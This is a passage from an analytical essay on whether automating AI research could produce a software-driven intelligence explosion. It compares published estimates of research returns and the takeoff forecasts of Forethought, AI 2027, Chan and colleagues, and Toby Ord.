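People can estimate r before AI automates any research. When software improves at a steady percentage rate, E^λ / A^β stays constant, so the growth of research labour times λ must equal the growth of software quality times β. Therefore:

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) made the best-known estimates of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they found an r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, which means total research has to grow nearly ninefold for productivity to double. Epoch AI's own replication gave 0.25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for 1930 to 2015, which gives an r of 0.31. If AI research were like the rest of the economy, automating it would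 bring a burst of progress that soon slowed down.

The fact that new ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, though people often cite Bloom and colleagues as if it did. Forethought puts r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though it thinks both may be somewhat too high. Chip companies have needed more and more research to keep improving their products, yet the products have improved much faster than the research has grown.

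Estimates for software lie between these extremes. The table gives Ho and Whitfill's 2025 results for three fields of AI, together with the economy-wide figure and an estimate for computer chess.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| American economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.32 | not given |
| Computer chess (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
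| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |

The chess estimate, which is slightly below the threshold, has the best data. Stockfish, a leading chess program, is an open project whose developers test each proposed change and estimate how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI could closely track both progress and effort over time, using the number of tests to measure effort. For the other fields, including language models, it had little more than an average rate of improvement over several years. The estimate for language models, the field that matters most, is above the threshold.

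Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was higher, at about 1 to 4. They began with estimates like those in the table and raised them by up to a factor of two for improvements after a model's main training, such as better prompting and tools, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. They then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without new hardware. All of these adjustments are guesses, and they are as large as the disagreement they are meant to resolve.

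### Problems with the estimates

Past algorithmic progress happened while computing power was growing, and some of it, including much of the Transformer's savings, depended on that growth. The estimate of r therefore depends heavily on which improvements one expects to continue on fixed hardware. The next table divides several published rates of progress by the same growth rate for research labour, about 2.4-fold a year, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes from staff numbers at leading AI companies.

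| What counts as progress | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| All stages of development, highest estimate | 10× | 2.7 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.5 |
| Cost of running a model with a given score, excluding hardware | 3.2× | 1.4 |
| Pretraining, at the scale of leading models | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| Pretraining, at small scale | 1.5× | 0.5 |
| Pretraining, only changes that help equally at every scale | 1.1× | 0.1 |

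The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about an explosion on fixed chips. AI researchers could still find ideas that improve models at the scale companies have already reached, and they would have more reason to look for ideas that don't need larger training runs. But the top row is too optimistic about this case, because it includes gains that came only because training runs kept growing.

The growth of research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. Missing a constant share of researchers wouldn't bias the estimate, because the formula uses only growth. But some of the research behind language models came from people the count leaves out. Residual connections, for example, came partly from computer vision. The true r is higher than the estimate if that outside research grew more slowly than the count, and lower if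 it grew faster.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort for language models another way, by combining OpenAI's staff with its computing power. By that measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, which gives an r of about 0.96. Their results for language models therefore fell on both sides of the threshold, depending on how they measured effort.

A more serious problem is that their formula for r treats AI researchers as the only input. If thinking provides only a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding compute for experiments raises that effort by only 26%, and the condition for acceleration becomes r/3 > 1. Even the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. This assumes that extra thinking can always partly make up for missing compute (σ = 1), and a lower σ would make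 acceleration harder still. But if better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs grow together and the original condition, r > 1, returns. Whether an explosion is possible on fixed chips may depend more on how much compute experiments need than on the differences between the fields in the first table.

The separate values of λ and β look odd as well. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three fields, Chan and colleagues get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Small teams of agents that share their discoveries sometimes show such increasing returns, but these are hard to believe for a whole research field, and harder still for millions of copies of one model. Whitfill and Wu exclude them by assuming that λ is at most 1.

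The high λ probably comes from the method. Epoch AI notes that its similar estimates for most fields amount to updating prior assumptions with a single data point, the average rate of software progress. One growth rate can determine the ratio of λ to β but not both values, so the individual values must come largely from the prior assumptions.

The growth data determine the ratio r = λ/β, so if λ is lowered to 1, β has to fall too, from 1.01 to about 0.72, which keeps r at 1.39. Capping λ at 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would reduce r to 0.99 and eliminate the explosion, but it would contradict the data. The strange λ is therefore not a good reason to reject the estimate of r, though it exaggerates how sharply progress would accelerate. Each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before if λ is 1.40, compared with 82% if λ is 1 and r is the same.

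All of these estimates also extrapolate a long way, because economists have tested the equation mainly where research and technology grew by a few per cent a year. The equation leaves out Trammell's limit on parallel work. The value of r won't stay constant either, since it must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to lie just above the first AI that can automate research, and infers that the sooner such an AI arrives, the more room for improvement there will be. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much room there will be.

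### When AI gets smarter as well as cheaper

In the equation, better software means more AI researchers of the same quality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the equation therefore models a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound, because at every stage the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, and would presumably do so when that would yield more progress.

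Chan and colleagues account for smarter AI by assuming its value rises in proportion to training efficiency. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can use the saving to train a more capable model, and they count each copy of that model as worth two copies of the old one. They describe this assumption as questionable, and the result depends heavily on it. If each copy were worth four of the old ones, research would accelerate with any r above 0.5. If each were worth only 1.4, r would have to be above about 2.

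Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides research into tasks, rather than treating a brilliant researcher as a large number of mediocre ones. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

With fixed chips and a fixed human staff, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both improve fast enough. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks, and is so efficient that its labour is practically unlimited. People still have to do the other half, so under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well some tasks can make up for others, research can reach only about six times what the staff would achieve alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. More efficient AI can bring research closer to the limit, but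 raising the limit requires AI that can do more of the tasks.

New abilities aren't enough by themselves either. If a company has 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, AI that learns the remaining tasks can never bring the total above 2,000, because the same chips have to cover more kinds of work.

Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year and compares it with the 2.4-fold growth in research labour, which gives 1.07. The estimate for capability takes more steps:

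1. On METR's tasks, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and more training compute for the rest.
3. METR's tasks vary in length in such a way that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do.
4. Compared with the growth in research labour, this gives a return of 3.45.

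The third step is the most doubtful. METR needs tasks that skilled people can finish while being timed, but real research includes projects that last for months. If long projects make up more of the work than METR's tasks suggest, AI will take over the remaining work more slowly. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling covers only 30% of that remaining work. That would cut the return on capability to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

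Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. At the central estimate, slowing efficiency gains by 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

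Companies could therefore learn a lot by measuring how quickly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. According to Tadepalli, knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. The four estimates behind the central figure differ by more than a factor of ten. Only one measures the cost of running models, while the others measure the cost of training, which doesn't determine how many AI researchers can run on a chip.

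The model leaves out experiment compute, and it also leaves out research that only a superhuman AI could do. It treats an AI that is better than the best human at a task, such as choosing research directions, as merely more efficient at that task. Within each task, a smarter researcher is interchangeable with a cheaper one, so the model can't represent an AI that has ideas no number of people would have had.

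### How near are current systems?

Capability is hard to put into an equation because it has no natural unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of computer chess, which has improved roughly linearly when measured by rating, but exponentially when measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Whether AI capabilities are accelerating can likewise depend on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues avoid much of this problem by following the feedback loop all the way around, from better algorithms to better AI and back to better algorithms, so that the unit of capability cancels out.

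Their threshold of 15% comes from asking whether an improvement in algorithms pays for the next one of the same size:

1. Both research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
2. Tripling algorithmic efficiency should help a model as much as tripling its training compute, which is worth about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. To pay for the next tripling, those seven points must triple the effective amount of research. That takes about 15% for each point, compounded continuously.

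For comparison, they used two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with the company's first coding agent. If AI didn't speed engineers up then and now makes them four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make them about 12 times as productive.

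The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of r. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill found for language models, the threshold drops to about 8%, which the 9% already exceeds. If r is 0.5, as the small-scale rate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold rises to about 31%.

However, 9% is probably too high, because it relies on what staff said about their own productivity, and labour is only part of research. If thinking accounts for a third of research effort, employees who are four times as productive raise that effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point, which is below even the 8% threshold. Averaged since early 2025, the feedback from AI to AI research looks too weak to sustain an acceleration without growth in staff or chips.

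An average over that period may hide a recent change. In METR's pilot experiment, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. A gain that large would meet the 15% threshold if Fable 5 scored less than about four points higher than Opus 4.6 and the rest of research sped up as much as that one task, which is unlikely. The estimates from Anthropic's staff also tripled, from fourfold in March to twelvefold in the autumn. That increase would meet the threshold if the estimates were accurate and applied to all of research, and if the models gained fewer than about seven points over that time. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level needed for an explosion, which is reasonable if "approaching" allows for a wide margin of error.

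Cunningham and colleagues add that the loop could sustain itself without making AI better at everything, because it needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. AI may become superhuman at well-defined optimisation while still lacking the data to learn work that is harder to measure. Mathematics and programming might then advance rapidly while progress elsewhere stayed slow. The acceleration could also spread to other fields, for instance if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

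A company can also accelerate without meeting the threshold, because the threshold assumes that inputs from outside the loop aren't growing. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to run more AI researchers and experiments. Epoch AI therefore considers accelerating growth from software and hardware together much easier to achieve than an explosion from software alone. The combined growth would also be slower, since each round has to wait for new chips.

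## How fast do the models say recursive improvement would go?

Even a reliable value of r would show only whether automated research speeds itself up, not how fast progress would be when AI takes over the research, how sharply the pace would then change, or where progress would stop. Several groups have guessed the missing numbers to make forecasts. Most of them assume that AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, so their forecasts cover only progress in software.

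### Three years of progress in one

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden give a range for each of four inputs to Forethought's model, in which 30 fast AIs replace each human researcher.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when the AIs take over | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research effort, with experiment compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
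| Doublings of the pace for each doubling of research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The returns in the second row are r multiplied by the share of research effort that comes from thinking, which Davidson and Houlden put at half. The middle value of 1.2 therefore corresponds to an r of 2.4. Progress accelerates as long as this product is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden's middle value for the initial speed-up is eightfold, which is lower than most of the estimates behind it. Five AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at their company had 30 copies of themselves working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged fivefold, which implies about tenfold for software because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of AI progress to it. When the same five researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28-fold. A formula like Greenblatt's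 gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose eight partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

They then ran many simulations, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges. In 57% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produced at least ten. They round these to 60% and 20%. A "year of progress" means an ordinary year's gains from software and hardware together, so making three years of progress in one requires software to improve at six times its usual pace. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

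The initial speed-up alone gives almost the same results. Davidson and Houlden assume it is equally likely to fall in each doubling between 2 and 32, which gives it a 60% chance of being above 6 and a 17% chance of being above 20, the pace needed for ten years of progress in one year. Over a full year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. With every input at its middle value, acceleration ends when software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, and by then the pace has risen by at most a third.

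The feedback loop matters more over short periods. The simulations give a 41% chance of three years of progress within four months. That requires 18 times the usual pace, and only 21% of the initial speed-ups are that large.

The 60% therefore depends mostly on how much AI researchers would speed up software progress when they first arrive, so the debate about experiment compute matters more to it than the debate about r. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 2/3, scarce compute would limit the speed-up to a factor of four. Three years of progress then couldn't fit into one until better software reduced the compute that experiments need.

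### The multipliers behind AI 2027

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long each step towards superintelligence would take people without help from AI, and then how many times faster AI would make the work. Their multipliers apply only to software.

| Step | Time with humans only | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
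| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The last column follows from the other two if the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each human-year of work done. For the second step:

calendar time = (19/25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years, or about 3.6 months

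If the multiplier stayed at 25, the step would take about nine months. The published medians for the second and third steps match this arithmetic. The median for the first step is slightly shorter because Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at a 25-fold speed-up by two routes. The first began with researchers who think 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thinking. From small informal polls, they guessed that this would cut progress per hour of thinking to 22% of its usual rate, which leaves a speed-up of about seven. They tripled that to account for 30 times as many researchers, multiplied it by 2.5 to make them all as good as the best, and roughly halved it because copies share blind spots, which gave 26. The second route started from the fivefold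 speed-up estimated by the same five researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite. They doubled it to cover software only and multiplied it by 2.5 for quality, which gave 24.

Both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which makes their agreement less impressive. That factor is roughly the square root of the sixfold gain that the survey of eight AI researchers had suggested for a company of top researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave little weight to a third method, which multiplied many separate speed-ups, because its result of 417 felt too high.

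The higher multipliers are extrapolated from differences between people. In the same survey, the median respondent valued the best researchers' taste at 3.25 times that of median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. They square 3.25 to get about ten, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A similar calculation for superintelligence gave a further factor of about 18, which they cut to eight because they expected diminishing returns.

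Much of the difference between 25 and Davidson and Houlden's eight comes from how the AI is defined. Davidson and Houlden's AIs are only as good as the people they replace, and without the factor of 2.5 for quality, 25 becomes 10. The larger disagreement is about what happens next. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that their central numbers imply returns of about 4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Their figure is higher because they think measures of efficiency miss much of the value of new abilities. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their own model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

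### What the forecasters have changed since

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since replaced this method. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how quickly AI gains research taste from how quickly it has moved through the human range on other skills, which gives slower improvement. In the AI 2027 calculation, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's central case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if taste is the only thing improving. Doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of simulations they shorten at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

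The revised model still gives a 38% chance of getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year. One reason is that the model includes growth in the supply of chips.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At that rate, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

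METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The change relies on METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, an estimate Tadepalli disputes.

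If a superhuman coder arrives earlier, progress afterwards won't necessarily be faster, though the two are correlated in the December 2025 model. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than AI 2027's central case, about twice the share among all simulations. But the forecasters built part of that correlation into the model, and Kokotajlo isn't sure it is right.

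### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues need only r's two components and a starting pace. With their values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, they calculate as follows:

1. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months.
2. Each doubling makes the pace about 1.31 times as fast, so the next one takes 76% as long.
3. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
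4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out the jump in labour when AI researchers first arrive. If that jump made software improve eight times as fast from the first day, as in Davidson and Houlden's middle case, the nine doublings would take about two months. Chan and colleagues also ignore shortages of experiment compute and data, which would slow progress.

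If the doublings keep shortening in this way, infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months. Software would be 512 times as efficient after 17 months and infinitely efficient less than two months later. Chan and colleagues note that the equation breaks down at such extremes. But it probably becomes inaccurate well before then, because it assumes every improvement makes the AI researchers better the moment they find it.

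### Why the length of a round matters

Toby Ord examines that assumption in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. His argument concerns vertical asymptotes, dates by which a growth curve has passed every finite level:

1. Improvement comes in rounds. AI researchers find a better design, the company builds it, and only then does a better researcher start on the next one. The length of a round is the generation time.
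2. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains are.
3. An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, and generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, take two months in total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.
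4. The gains themselves can be small. If infinitely many rounds fit in, adding the same amount each time is enough, because the total still passes every level.

Even huge gains in each generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. The usual equation treats improvement as continuous, so longer generations and smaller gains look the same in it, and forecasters can easily miss the difference.

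Growth without an asymptote can still outpace any exponential. Suppose every round takes three months and squares the AI's capability on some scale. Starting from 2, capability reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 at the end of the first year. This sequence eventually overtakes every exponential, since an exponential multiplies by the same factor each round, but it is finite on every date. Ord thinks this kind of growth, a rare special case in the usual equations, becomes the normal form of explosive growth once rounds take time.

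Forecasters therefore can't infer an asymptote from rising growth rates. If an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would eventually outpace any exponential but never reach an asymptote. Progress can also be fast without an asymptote. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Rounds as long as a training run

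The forecasts soon require rounds of improvement much shorter than a three-month training run. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. AI researchers can keep finding improvements while a new model is training, but they don't become better researchers until it is ready.

If the AI researchers follow the same equation but receive upgrades only every three months, nine doublings take about 27 months instead of 17. With monthly upgrades, they take about 21 months. Neither case has the asymptote at 19 months.

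AI 2027 has a similar problem. Its step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher takes 3.6 months, long enough for only one three-month training run, and its last step takes 1.9 months, which is too short for one. The multiplier could rise as smoothly as the calculation assumes only if training runs became much shorter or the company kept upgrading its existing models.

Davidson and Houlden tested the first possibility. In a variant of their model, training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, because the company uses some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of making the model more capable. They estimate very roughly that the pace doubles after five doublings of software quality in an explosion, or after six if some of the gains go to shortening training. This changes the headline results by no more than two percentage points. But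 the variant assumes that training can keep getting shorter, so that a three-month run would have to take nine days at ten times the original pace.

Improving an existing model avoids a long training run. A company can give the model further training, better tools or more efficient code, and Chan and colleagues suggest doing this repeatedly. The later stages of training can improve a model a lot, as they did for OpenAI's o3. It is unclear how much one underlying model can be improved this way, and reinforcement learning also takes time.

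Ord expects the fastest methods of self-improvement to stop producing gains soonest. An AI can rewrite the software around itself within seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, it will probably soon stop finding improvements. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

He therefore expects generation time to shrink for a while and then reach a minimum. Suppose that each round doubles software quality, the first takes three months, and each later one is 10% shorter. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into 30 months. If no round can take less than a week, rounds stop getting shorter after about 28 months, and software then doubles every week. Growth is then exponential again, at 13 times the original rate, until software nears its limits.

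The AI Futures Project left retraining out of its forecasts until August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a simulation of the leading model's training run, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in the forecasts. They warn that they may have missed similar delays, so Halstead adjusts the forecasting model's output so that a quarter of simulations take at least six months to get from automated coding to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

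### How far could software improve?

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits of software by comparing AI with the human brain. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate research takes about 10²⁸ operations, and that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. The AI would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient to learn as well as a person, and they allow for anything from 100 to a million times. They then guess how far human learning is from the best possible:

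| Possible improvement on human learning | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain-sized network | 10× | 100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3× | 10× |
| Better data | 3× | 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× | 100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3× | 10× |
| Better learning algorithms | 3× | 30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3× | 10× |

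The low values multiply to about 10⁴ and the high values to about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10¹⁰ because it seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, that leaves room for 6 to 16 years of progress.

The first row, which has the widest range, comes from applying a rule about language models to brains. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens for each adjustable value. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second, so by that rule it is far too large for its data. The rule may not apply to brains. Davidson and Houlden also know of no measured gain in training efficiency much larger than a hundredfold, and the total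 is far beyond that.

Others expect much lower limits. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, by default caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, who consider the cap far too low. It would allow only about four years' worth of progress on fixed chips, so ten years' worth could never happen in one year. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-driven explosion would increase efficiency even tenfold.

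Progress could also stop well short of the best possible software. Ord points out that the best neural network may be far less capable than the best AI the same chips could run, and that the available data may lack what an AI needs to learn some skills. Two explosions might therefore end at quite different levels of ability.

### What moves each forecast most

In Davidson and Houlden's model, the initial speed-up matters most for how fast the intelligence explosion goes. Doubling it makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast and doubles its highest pace. The chance of ten years of progress in one year depends more on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, because ten years of progress is impossible if there is room for only six.

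AI 2027's forecast is most sensitive to how long people would need to take the next step without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 19 years by supposing that ten years of research would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more would produce one as good as its best. Those five years increase total research 1.5-fold. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19 years. If going from median to best took ten years instead of five, the next step would take 60 years of human work instead of 19, and 11 months with AI instead of 3.6. Their 80% range for the 19 years is 2.3 to 380, which with the same multipliers means anything from two weeks to six years.

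The AI Futures Project's newer model gives a slower forecast than AI 2027, mostly because of its estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste as effective compute grows. Tests such as *TasteVal* could therefore change this forecast more than further measurements of coding speed.

Chan and colleagues' result depends first on r being above 1, and then on λ. With the same r, the pace takes about 23 months to rise tenfold if λ is 1, and about three years if it is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use. If the starting pace is slower, with algorithms only tripling in efficiency each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the original 17 months become 29.

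Ord gives no date, but in his account the shortest achievable generation time determines how fast the explosion can become. Outsiders know little about how long a generation now takes at AI companies, and he suggests requiring the leading companies to report this, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.
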